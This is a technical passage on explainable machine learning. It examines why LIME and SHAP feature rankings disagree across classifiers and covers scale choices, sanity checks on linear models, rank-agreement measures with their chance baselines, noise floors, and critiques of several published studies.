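Without binning, a LIME coefficient is a slope. Patel points out that it is the change in the prediction per standard deviation of the feature in the training data. A SHAP value is a contribution, which is the slope multiplied by the applicant's distance from the feature's average. The first feature has the steeper slope, but the applicant is close to average on it, so it explains little of why their score is above average.

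Which ranking is useful depends on what the applicant wants to know. Contributions explain why the score differs from the average. Slopes show which feature would move the score most, but only if a change of one standard deviation is about equally feasible for each feature. Salih and colleagues warn that slopes describe a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, which is unrealistic when features move together.

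Multiplying each unbinned LIME coefficient by the applicant's standardised distance from the mean removes this disagreement. The results are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, the same as the SHAP values. This conversion is only approximate for a curved model, but any remaining difference no longer comes from comparing slopes with contributions.

Default LIME, with binning, measures something else again. For a model that adds up one term per feature, the coefficient is the average of the feature's term in the applicant's quartile minus its average in the other three quartiles. If the feature has a mean of 0 overall and a mean of m in the applicant's quartile, the other three quartiles must average −m/3. For a linear model the coefficient is therefore 4/3 × weight × m. In a normal distribution, m is about 0.32 in the quartile just above the median and 1.27 in the top quartile, which gives the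 last row of the table. (The package's draws within a quartile follow the data only approximately, so its actual coefficients would differ a little.)

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for linear models, binned LIME gives each feature a coefficient proportional to its weight in the model and ignores features the model doesn't use. But the factor of proportionality depends on the quartile, so the coefficients don't necessarily rank features by weight. Günther and colleagues list LIME among methods that compute variants of gradients (slopes), which describes unbinned LIME better than the binned default.

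Binned LIME and SHAP rank the same feature first in the table, but they don't always agree. If the applicant's value on the second feature fell from 1.5 standard deviations above average to 0.66, just inside the quartile above the median, SHAP would give that feature 0.66 and still rank it first, ahead of the next value, 0.4. Binned LIME would give it only 0.43 and rank it behind the first feature, at 0.87, because binned LIME treats every value in a quartile the same.

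Values near a quartile boundary cause the opposite problem. If the second feature moves from just below the median to just above it, its SHAP value hardly changes, but its binned LIME weight jumps from −0.43 to +0.43. Two almost identical applicants can therefore get clearly different LIME rankings.

Binning can still improve the fit. In Patel's study of a random forest, the linear model's weighted R² (the share of the variation in the forest's predictions that it reproduces) had a median of 0.55 without binning and 0.62 with it. Without binning, it was below 0.5 for a fifth of the explanations. Even with binning, the median fit leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. A good fit also doesn't show that the coefficients measure what the reader thinks they measure.

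### Probability or log-odds

Switching from log-odds to probabilities can reorder a SHAP ranking, as an earlier example showed. The next table shows another case step by step, using a reference applicant with log-odds of 0 (a probability of 50%) as the baseline.

| Feature | Log-odds | Effect on probability if added first | Effect if added last | SHAP value for probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
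| A | +2.0 (2) | +0.381 | +0.045 | +0.245 (3) |
| B | −1.9 (3) | −0.370 | −0.217 | −0.262 (2) |
| C | −3.0 (1) | −0.453 | −0.473 | −0.431 (1) |

A and B swap places because A adds little once B and C have pushed the probability down to 0.7%.

Users may mix the two scales without noticing, because the defaults differ.

| Explainer and classifier | Default scale |
|---|---|
| LIME, any classifier | Probability |
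| KernelSHAP, any classifier | Scale of the function supplied, so probability for scikit-learn's `predict_proba` |
| TreeSHAP, scikit-learn random forest | Probability |
| TreeSHAP, XGBoost or LightGBM classifier | Log-odds |
| LinearSHAP, logistic regression | Log-odds |

The last row follows from the closed form, which uses the model's weights directly. PlexusOne's *LinearSHAP*, documentation for a version in the Go programming language, lists the log-odds scale. Choosing the fastest explainer for each classifier would thus put logistic regression and the random forest on different scales.

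For the four classifiers compared here, probability is the practical choice because a forest can predict exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite, and soft voting already works with probabilities. Anyone who needs log-odds can limit the forest's probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but the limits will affect the attributions of extreme cases and should be reported.

KernelSHAP can compute SHAP values in log-odds in two ways, which give different results. The user can supply a function that returns log-odds, or supply one that returns probabilities and set `link="logit"`. The second method averages the probabilities over the background rows before converting the average to log-odds. For example, if two background applicants have predicted probabilities of 50% and 99%, the average is 74.5%, or log-odds of 1.07. Averaging their log-odds directly gives 2.30. Only the first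 method reproduces the closed-form SHAP values for logistic regression.

### Checking the software on models with known contributions

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues (2021) compared LIME and SHAP attributions with the true log-odds terms of logistic regression and naive Bayes. They gave both methods the log-odds function and 5,000 samples, then computed the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute true terms for each test row. The journal version, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023), repeated the test on the same 20 classification datasets and added 20 more for linear regression.

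The results for linear regression were good, with average correlations of 0.89 for LIME and 0.92 for SHAP. The results for the classifiers were poor, and much worse in 2023 than in 2021. The next table gives the averages for all 20 classification datasets. It also gives separate averages, calculated from the published results for each dataset, for the six datasets that have only numerical features and the 14 that also have categorical ones, such as occupation.

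| Average rank correlation, 2021 → 2023 | All 20 datasets | 6 numerical only | 14 with categorical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.50 → 0.26 | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.39 → 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.01 |
| Naive Bayes, LIME | 0.55 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.52 → −0.06 |
| Naive Bayes, SHAP | 0.40 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.36 → 0.11 |

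Rahnama and colleagues concluded that LIME and SHAP failed this sanity check for classifiers and can't currently be trusted for high-stakes classification. One explanation they suggested is that logistic regression and naive Bayes have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression. This can't explain the failure for logistic regression, because they applied LIME and SHAP to its log-odds, which are a weighted sum just like the output of linear regression.

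The decline probably has a different cause, a change in how the study handled categorical features. In the table, practically all of the decline comes from the datasets with those features. Results on the numerical datasets hardly changed between the two versions, and LIME's 0.84 for logistic regression on them is close to its result for linear regression.

Categorical features are a problem for the yardstick itself. The researchers one-hot encoded them, giving each category its own column with a 1 for rows in that category and a 0 for all others. Suppose the column for self-employment has a weight of 1.0 and 20% of applicants are self-employed. For an applicant who is not, the "true" term is 1.0 × 0 = 0, but SHAP gives 1.0 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.2. With many such columns, most of the true terms are tied at zero while the SHAP values are not, which lowers the correlation even if SHAP works perfectly.

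SHAP's scores for numerical features also look too low. Standardised columns have a mean of zero, so the closed form, weight × (value − mean), equals the "true" term, weight × value. SHAP with the training data as background should therefore score 1.0 for logistic regression, but it averaged 0.68 and scored only 0.46 on the Haberman dataset. Sampling can't explain the Haberman score, because three features give only eight patterns to evaluate. Some setting, such as the background data, must have differed from what the closed form assumes.

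Results from the study's third method, local permutation importance, support the same conclusion. This method replaces a feature's value with each value in its column in turn and averages the change in the prediction. For an additive model, this average equals minus the SHAP value if the column and the background data contain the same rows, so the two methods should rank features identically by absolute size. Yet in the 2021 version, the permutation method scored 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.63 for naive Bayes, while SHAP scored 0.40 for both. This difference surprised the researchers, who had no good explanation for it. Different reference rows or software settings would explain it.

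### Are the "true" terms really true?

The correlations also depend on what counts as a contribution of zero. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues anticipated the objection that many sets of numbers add up to the same log-odds. They answered that theirs is the only decomposition that the model itself uses. But for any number m,

b + wx = (b + wm) + w(x − m)

so one can move part of any term into the constant without changing a single prediction. The model determines how a term changes with the feature, but not where the term is zero.

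Moving a feature's zero point can reverse the sign of its contribution. In an example from *Explaining Linear Models* (2024), weight × value for a low-income applicant is −1.15 before standardisation and +0.39 after it, although the predicted risk is the same. Weight × (value − mean) gives +0.39 in both cases.

In the 2021 version's experiments, SHAP's average correlation for logistic regression was 0.40 after standardisation but 0.62 after robust scaling, which subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the first and third quartiles. In 2023, LIME scored higher than SHAP on standardised columns (0.26 against 0.21) but lower after robust scaling (0.19 against 0.30). Rescaling a column changes exact SHAP values for a linear model only through the penalty used in training, but it also moves the zero point of the "true" terms, so which method scores higher depends partly on how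 those terms are defined.

The solution is to subtract each term's average over the background data. For an additive model, exact SHAP values then equal the true terms by definition. This makes the test useless as evidence that SHAP is a better method than LIME, but very useful for finding mistakes in the set-up. It can be run before any comparison of rankings:

1. Train a logistic regression on the study's own data and calculate weight × (value − background mean) for the rows to explain.
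2. Run KernelSHAP on its log-odds with the same background data and no feature selection. With up to 11 features, the results should match apart from rounding. If they don't, check the background data, the order of the columns and the output scale.
3. Run LIME without binning on the same function. Its coefficients should equal the weights per standard deviation, apart from the slight shrinkage by the ridge penalty. With binning, compare them with the quartile formula above.
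4. Repeat the test with naive Bayes. SHAP should still match. Unbinned LIME will not, because the terms are usually curved, and the size of the gap shows how much a straight line misses.

If a set-up can't recover the contributions in a logistic regression, there is little reason to trust its ranking for a forest. Passing this test doesn't guarantee good explanations of a forest, though, because a forest has interactions. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* applies the same idea to formulas, neural networks and other additive models, including thousands of artificial tasks, and its results suggest that all the tested methods, including LIME and SHAP, eventually fail.

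### Settings to fix and report

For a comparison of the four classifiers, the following choices are a reasonable starting point.

- **Software:** Report the package, any wrapper around it, and the version. For SHAP, also name the explainer used for each classifier.
- **Output:** Explain the probability of the same class for every classifier. In a two-class problem, switching classes reverses the signs but leaves the ranking by absolute size unchanged.
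- **Columns:** Give the explainer one column per real feature and do any one-hot encoding inside the classifier's pipeline. Patel's forest used 106 encoded columns, but the explainers worked with the original 12. Otherwise occupation would have received 15 separate attributions, and LIME would have created people with two occupations or none.
- **SHAP background:** Use the same real training rows for all classifiers, and pass them to TreeSHAP too. Report how many there are and how they were chosen.
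- **SHAP budget:** Turn off feature selection. With up to 11 features, let KernelSHAP evaluate every pattern. With more, report the number of patterns.
- **LIME binning:** Report whether it is on. If it is off, rank the features by coefficient × standardised distance from the mean when comparing them with SHAP, and say so.
- **LIME neighbourhood:** Report the kernel width, the distance measure, the number of samples and whether the samples are centred on the case. Try at least one narrower kernel to see whether the ranking changes.
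- **LIME selection:** Use all features and cut the list to the top k afterwards.
- **LIME fit:** Report the weighted R² for each classifier. If LIME fits logistic regression well and the forest badly, a difference between their rankings may come from the poor fit.
- **Seeds:** Record the random seeds and use several for each explanation. Using the same seeds for all classifiers gives them the same artificial variants, so that less of the difference between their rankings is due to chance.

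## How to measure agreement between two rankings

Comparing two classifiers or two explanation methods means comparing two rankings of the same features for the same case. A single number is a convenient summary of their agreement, but the common measures can give very different values for the same two rankings, and some are high even for random rankings.

### Six measures and what they miss

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work when they would say that two explanations disagree. Most checked whether the explanations had the same top features (21 of 25), gave those features the same signs (19) and put them in the same order (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost all (24) said one can't directly compare the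 sizes of attributions from different methods.

The table shows the main measures the researchers derived from these answers, along with Kendall's correlation and rank-biased overlap, each applied to the orders A B C D E and B A C E D.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Share of the top k features that both rankings have in common | 1.0 for k = 3 | The order within the top k |
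| Top-k rank agreement | Share of the top k places that hold the same feature in both | 1/3 for k = 3 | Near misses: one place off counts the same as dropping out |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k features that both have in common with the same sign | Needs signs | The order within the top k |
| Spearman's correlation | How far each feature moves | 0.8 | Whether the changes are at the top or the bottom |
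| Kendall's correlation | How many pairs of features change order | 0.6 | Whether the changes are at the top or the bottom |
| Rank-biased overlap | Overlap of the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, with more weight on the top | 0.77 | Signs |

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/(d³ − d), where d is the number of features and S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's two ranks. In the example, four features move by one place, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of features in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Krishna and colleagues used the share of pairs in the same order, which is 0.8 here. This share contains the same information as Kendall's correlation but is higher whenever the rankings differ.

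These two rankings disagree on the first feature, yet their agreement scores range from 0.33 to 1.0. How often the first feature matches is therefore worth reporting separately.

Rank-biased overlap is more sensitive to changes at the top. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, calculate it as

(1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + pᵈ⁻¹A_d) + pᵈ

where A₁ is the overlap of the top 1, A₂ the overlap of the top 2 and so on, and p is 1 − 1/d. The overlaps in the example are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1. Swapping A and B costs 0.2, while swapping D and E costs only 0.03. Spearman's correlation deducts 0.1 for either swap. But this version of the measure never gets near zero. For five features, even a complete reversal scores 0.53, so the example's 0.77 is only about halfway between the worst possible score and a perfect one.

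Hwang and colleagues also use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features shared by two top-k lists by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two top-3 lists share two features, their overlap is 0.67 but their Jaccard index is 0.5, so one can't directly compare results from studies that use different measures.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

If two rankings of d features are random, each feature in one top k has a probability of k/d of being in the other, so the expected overlap is also k/d. This is 0.09 for the top 3 of 35 features and 0.71 for the top 5 of 7. In the second case, the overlap can't fall below 0.6, because two sets of five drawn from seven features must share at least three.

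| Expected score of two random rankings | Top 3 of 35 | Top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Top-k rank agreement | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Share of all pairs in the same order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman's and Kendall's correlations | 0 | 0 |

A simple way to correct for chance is (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Two rankings of seven features that share four of their top five then score 0.30, about the same as two rankings of 35 features that share one of their top three (0.27).

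The Spearman correlation between two random rankings averages zero, but it varies more when there are fewer features. For d features, its standard deviation is 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.5 for five features and 0.17 for 35. Thackshanaramana counts two models as disagreeing substantially when their correlation is below 0.5. Two random rankings reach 0.5 or more 22.5% of the time with five features, but only about once in a thousand times with 35, so a fixed threshold is much stricter when there are many features.

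Two rankings can agree more than chance, however, just because some features matter for nearly every case. A stricter baseline is the agreement between one model's ranking for an applicant and the other model's ranking for a different applicant. If the two models' rankings for the same applicant agree no more than this, the same features matter in both models generally, but there is no evidence of agreement specific to that applicant.

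### Ties, tiny attributions and signs

Features with almost no effect can raise or lower the correlation between two rankings. Suppose only two of ten features, A and B, affect a prediction, and two explanations put them in opposite order. If the other eight attributions are exactly zero and the software breaks ties by column order, those eight features get the same ranks in both explanations, and Spearman's correlation is 0.99. If instead both explanations rank A first and B second, but the other eight attributions are tiny random numbers, Spearman's correlation averages only 0.49, even though the explanations agree on the order of the two features that affect the prediction.

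Exactly tied features should share their average rank. Standard correlation functions do this if they are given the absolute attributions instead of precomputed ranks. Hwang and colleagues instead left ties in whatever order the sorting software produced. Near-ties need a judgement about what counts as a real difference. One option is to treat attributions as zero if they are smaller than their own variation between runs, and to report how many features remain nonzero.

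Passing raw attributions to a correlation function also causes a problem, because the function ranks features from most positive to most negative instead of by absolute size. In the loan case, the SHAP values are +18, +12, −5 and −2 for the forest and +8, +24, −9 and −1 for logistic regression. Their Spearman correlation is 0.8 when the features are ranked by signed value but only 0.4 when they are ranked by absolute size.

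Ranking features by absolute value ignores their signs, so two explanations can rank the same feature first while giving it opposite signs. Sign agreement detects this, but it requires attributions that measure the same thing. LIME without binning returns slopes, so a feature that raises the risk gets a positive number even for an applicant whose value is below average. SHAP gives that applicant a negative number for the same feature.

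### Compare each case before averaging

Many studies average the absolute attributions over all cases and then compare the two average rankings. This can hide complete disagreement, as in this invented example with two applicants.

| | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 10 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Second applicant | 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

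The averages are identical, but the most important feature differs between the models for both applicants. It is safer to measure agreement for each case first and then summarise it. Besides an average, the summary should include, for example, the share of cases in which the top-ranked feature differs and the level of agreement in the tenth of cases where it is lowest.

### Setting the noise floor

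To measure the noise floor, there are three things to vary, one at a time:

1. **The explainer's seed.** Run LIME or SHAP again on the same trained model with the same background data.
2. **The background data.** Draw new background rows for SHAP and keep the model fixed.
3. **The trained model.** Train the same type of classifier again and keep the explainer's settings and seed fixed.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also recommends varying each source of randomness separately and reporting how often each feature appears in the top k. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each case, but the pairs aren't independent because they share runs. Patel resampled whole cases to compute confidence intervals.

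Once we know the noise floor, we can subtract it from the disagreement between classifiers. Suppose the average correlation is 0.90 between two forest runs, 1.00 between two logistic regression runs, and 0.70 between a forest run and a logistic regression run. If the classifiers did not really differ, we would expect the last correlation to be about 0.95, the average of the first two. The difference between the classifiers therefore lowers the correlation by about 0.25.

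### Why shared seeds matter

Patel's 2026 experiment shows how easily one can misread a noise floor. He trained a random forest on the census records and kept it fixed. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to the forest, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges. He explained the same 120 predictions with and without this change, running LIME five times and SHAP three times.

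| Median Spearman correlation | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, two different seeds | 0.944 | 0.997 |
| Exact age against age range, same seed | 0.986 to 1.000 | 0.979 to 1.000 |

With 12 features, two separate swaps of neighbouring features produce a correlation of 0.986. A correlation of 0.944 could mean that one feature fell three places and two other pairs of neighbours swapped. Rerunning LIME therefore changed its ranking more than representing age differently in the data did.

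This doesn't mean that the change made LIME more stable. Two LIME runs with the same seed use the same artificial people, so any peculiarity of that sample affects both rankings in the same way and largely cancels out. The noise floor compares runs with different seeds, so these peculiarities don't cancel out. Patel points out this difference and concludes only that the change had a small effect relative to LIME's variation between runs.

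A like-for-like comparison would compare the exact-age run under one seed with the age-range run under another. Shared seeds are better for estimating the effect of a change, while different seeds show how much two independently produced explanations would differ. The same applies when comparing classifiers. If that comparison uses shared seeds but the noise floor uses different ones, the floor overstates the noise in the comparison and can hide a real difference.

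The rankings also did not reflect changes in the attributions. The median change in age's SHAP attribution was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change from a new seed, depending on the age ranges, while the median overlap of the top three features stayed at 1.0. A stable method isn't necessarily correct, since one that always returned the same numbers would have a perfect noise floor even if those numbers were wrong.

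### How noisy SHAP is

SHAP's near-perfect 0.997 doesn't hold for every dataset, or for runs that draw new background rows. Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time. Their models included random forests, but their most detailed results are for a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Neural network, random background rows | Pairs of runs with a different first feature | Cases with at least one change of first feature in five runs |
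|---|---|---|
| German Credit (988 applicants) | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes (392 patients) | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers) | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features changed in 10% to 65% of pairs of runs, depending on the model and how background rows were chosen. The researchers suggest that many attributions are small and close together, so small fluctuations reorder them. The Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions barely reflected these changes.

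The paper opens with a German Credit applicant whom the network rated 94% likely to be a bad risk. No feature was in this applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs. This case is extreme. For the median applicant in the same data, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

Using more background rows reduces these differences. On Give Me Some Credit, raising their number from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19% for the neural network. On Diabetes, the differences almost disappeared when SHAP used all 313 training rows, because the software could also evaluate every pattern of the dataset's eight features. On German Credit, which has 16 features, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with all the training rows, because the software evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 patterns.

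Replacing the background rows with cluster averages also makes SHAP very stable, but the ranking can differ from the one computed with the full training data. With cluster averages, the top three features for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit differed from the full-data ranking in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

### What changes when the model is retrained

Hwang and colleagues also kept the explainer fixed and retrained the models. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, but new background rows changed them more on two large datasets. Rerunning the explainer without retraining the model therefore isn't enough when there are only a few hundred training rows.

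Explanations from retrained models may also fall into separate groups instead of scattering around one average. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) trained the same type of model many times on the same data and grouped the models' SHAP explanations by similarity. The explanations formed a single group for neural networks trained on breast cancer data, but separate groups for networks trained on census income data, even though the census income networks had nearly identical accuracy. An average over such groups could describe a model that training never produces.

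Changing the seed made no difference for logistic regression on the breast cancer data because the fitting method has no randomness. Retraining with a new seed would therefore give perfect agreement, which is meaningless as a noise floor. The same applies to Gaussian naive Bayes. For both classifiers, retraining on random resamples of the training rows is a more informative test. The logistic regression explanations did fall into groups according to the strength of the regularisation penalty, so that classifier should also be retrained with other penalties that give about the same accuracy.

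### Certifying the top of a ranking

Two features are more likely to swap places between runs when the gap between their attributions is small relative to the sampling error. Suppose their true attributions differ by 1 percentage point and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two runs will then disagree on their order 36% of the time. Using four times as many samples halves the standard deviation and lowers the disagreement rate to 14%.

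Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use this idea to test whether the top of a ranking would stay the same with unlimited sampling. If all attributions have the same sampling error, their test for first place amounts to an ordinary two-sided comparison of the first and second features. If that test succeeds, they test the second feature against those ranked below it, and continue down the ranking until a test fails.

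If the forest's SHAP values in the loan case (18, 12, 5 and 2 by absolute size) each have a standard error of 2 points, the p-values for the first three places are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.29. At the 5% level, the test supports ranking late payments first and the debt share second, but not income third. A variant tests only whether the top k features are correct, regardless of order.

Adding samples and rerunning the ordinary test until it succeeds is wrong, because every rerun is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives that work for SHAP and LIME. One is a sequential test that remains valid however often it is run, and the other calculates how many more samples to take for the closest pairs of features. With an error rate of 10%, at least 90% of repeated runs should return the same top features.

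The guarantee assumes that the errors are independent and normal. KernelSHAP's errors are slightly correlated, but in the paper's experiments the tests remained valid and were somewhat conservative. Absolute values close to zero are not normally distributed, so certifying places far down the ranking is riskier. More importantly, the tests cover only sampling error, so a certified ranking can still change with a different penalty, another set of training rows or a switch from SHAP to LIME.

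### Disagreement between methods on the same model

After the interviews, Krishna and colleagues measured how often methods disagree about the same model. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on a set of news articles, a set of images and two tables. The tables were German Credit, with 20 features, and COMPAS, with seven features describing criminal defendants. For each table they trained logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, but the gradient-based methods don't work for the tree models.

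Sampling noise probably explains little of what the researchers found. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 patterns of features, and for LIME they added samples until the attributions settled. But they judged this by the Euclidean distance between attributions, which can be small even when ranks change.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Among the gradient methods, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, and gradients multiplied by the feature values agreed with integrated gradients, but these two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

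Chance explains some of the other patterns. Top-five overlap and the share of pairs in the same order gave higher scores than the other measures, but two random rankings of seven features would average 0.71 and 0.50 on them. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and its chance level is also lower there (0.05 against 0.14). Disagreement on the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement on logistic regression, which the researchers took as a sign that disagreement may increase with model complexity.

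They then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most strongly, so participants would probably have reported more disagreement in typical cases.

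Participants who saw a disagreement also said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradients multiplied by feature values in 7%. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used other measures, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

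Choosing by intuition is especially risky when the explanation is meant to find faults in the model, because an implausible explanation can be the useful one, as it was in the newsgroup example of Ribeiro and colleagues.

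## How far rankings differ between classifier families

The largest study of this question is Thackshanaramana's *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, from March 2026 (a "hypothesis class" is a classifier family). It found that SHAP rankings from two tree-based models were usually similar, but rankings from a tree-based model and logistic regression often weren't, even when both models predicted the same class. Some smaller studies find the same pattern, while others find strong agreement. The size of the difference depends heavily on the data and settings. Very little of the evidence covers naive Bayes or voting ensembles.

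### Five models on 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana compared logistic regression, a random forest and three programs for boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) on 24 datasets. The datasets came from fields such as medicine, finance and physics and had between 4 and 856 features. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Thackshanaramana trained every model at default settings with three random seeds. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost.

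The comparison covers only test cases where all five models predicted the same class. Five models make ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 explained cases, about 130 per dataset and seed.

| Mean Spearman correlation | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| LightGBM | | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
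| CatBoost | | | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.398 |

Across all comparisons, the mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression, a gap of 0.261. The correlation was below 0.5, Thackshanaramana's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of all pairs, and below 0.3 in 18.0%. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. This is better evidence than the large number of comparisons, because the ten comparisons for each case aren't independent.

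In the table, the boosted models' rankings have an average correlation of 0.72 with each other, 0.60 with the forest's and 0.42 with logistic regression's. About two fifths of the drop from 0.72 to 0.42 occurs within the tree family, so there is no clean break between trees and logistic regression.

The two models' top threes also differed by at least one feature in 76.8% of all pairs and in 87.6% of pairs that included logistic regression. Each case contributes six pairs of tree models and four pairs with logistic regression, so the share for two tree models must be about 70%. Only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common. With 20 features, the median in the study, two random top threes would have no feature in common 60% of the time.

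Two cases show how these differences can affect people. The first uses Adult, a census dataset that isn't among the 24. XGBoost and logistic regression made the same income prediction for each of 200 people, but their top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mostly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore find sex near the top of the explanations for logistic regression but not for XGBoost.

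The second case is COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. For defendants whom both models classified as high risk, the top feature was prior convictions for XGBoost, with 38% of the total attribution, and age for logistic regression, with 42%. In the paper's worked example, each model ranks the other's top feature second, so the rankings differ less than the top features alone suggest. Thackshanaramana gives a correlation of 0.30 for that example, but ranking the seven COMPAS features by the printed percentages gives 0.72, well above the threshold below which disagreement counts as substantial. Signed SHAP values might explain the lower figure, but the paper doesn't print them.

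### How much of the gap comes from the settings

Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression but did not state the output scale. With TreeSHAP's defaults, the attributions would be in log-odds for the boosted trees and in probabilities for the forest. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) reports a mix of scales, with log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost and probabilities for the other models.

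A mismatch of scales probably explains little of the gap between trees and logistic regression. KernelSHAP's scale matched only the forest's if it explained probabilities, and only the boosted trees' if it explained log-odds. Either way, logistic regression shared a scale with only some of the tree models, yet its correlations with all of them fell between 0.398 and 0.425. The mismatch could account for some of the difference between the forest and the boosted trees, though Thackshanaramana attributes that difference to how a forest averages its trees.

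The choice of explainer is a more serious problem. The paper mentions no background data for TreeSHAP. If none was used, TreeSHAP accounted for correlations between features and KernelSHAP did not. This difference would have affected every comparison with logistic regression but none between two tree models.

KernelSHAP also evaluated only 1,000 combinations of features. That is enough to cover every combination of up to nine features, but 18 of the 24 datasets have more, so their combinations had to be sampled. For the dataset with 856 features, 1,000 combinations is barely more than one per feature, and some versions of the software would also set all but ten attributions to zero. Thackshanaramana reports that trees and logistic regression agree least on datasets with more than 50 features (a mean correlation of 0.287), which are the datasets where KernelSHAP is least reliable. Using the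 closed form to calculate SHAP values for logistic regression would have avoided the problem.

**Default model settings** may have widened the gap as well. In *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?*, Benymon (2026) tested how well five models ranked adults with high blood pressure above those without it. Tuning raised XGBoost's area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.782 with default settings to 0.813, the same score logistic regression reached without tuning. The tuned models for the basic set of features used shallow trees, three to five splits deep. Default trees can be deeper and fit noise, which their feature rankings then reflect.

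Another possible cause is how the categories were coded. Thackshanaramana's feature counts match the original tables, and marital status gets a single attribution in the Adult results, which suggests that each category entered the models as a number. If so, logistic regression has to treat marital status as a scale from, say, divorced to widowed, while a tree can pick out married people with a couple of splits. One-hot encoding would remove this limitation.

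The paper's sample code also passes signed SHAP values to the correlation function. If the main analysis did the same, the published correlations compare features ranked from the most positive SHAP value to the most negative, not by absolute size.

### The control and its noise floor

To rule out retraining noise, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost with different seeds on the same rows of each of 20 datasets. The correlation between the resulting rankings was 1.000 every time, compared with an average of 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana considers this the paper's central result and concludes that the classifier family accounts for the entire gap.

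But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every column for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect, and the control compared two identical models. Retraining on resampled rows would have given a real noise floor.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, compared classifier families on a single dataset. They used 47 features to predict whether 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and three neural networks on 20 random splits of the data. To explain all six models, they used their own version of KernelSHAP, which they first checked against the closed form for logistic regression.

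When they retrained the same type of model on another split, the Jaccard index of the top five features averaged 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the forest. Between different types of model it averaged 0.44, even though they had averaged each model's ranking over all 20 runs, which removes much of the noise. Random rankings would score about 0.06. Changing the type of model therefore changed the top five features more than retraining did. Logistic regression relied heavily on the destination country, while the tree models relied more on quantity, price and weight.

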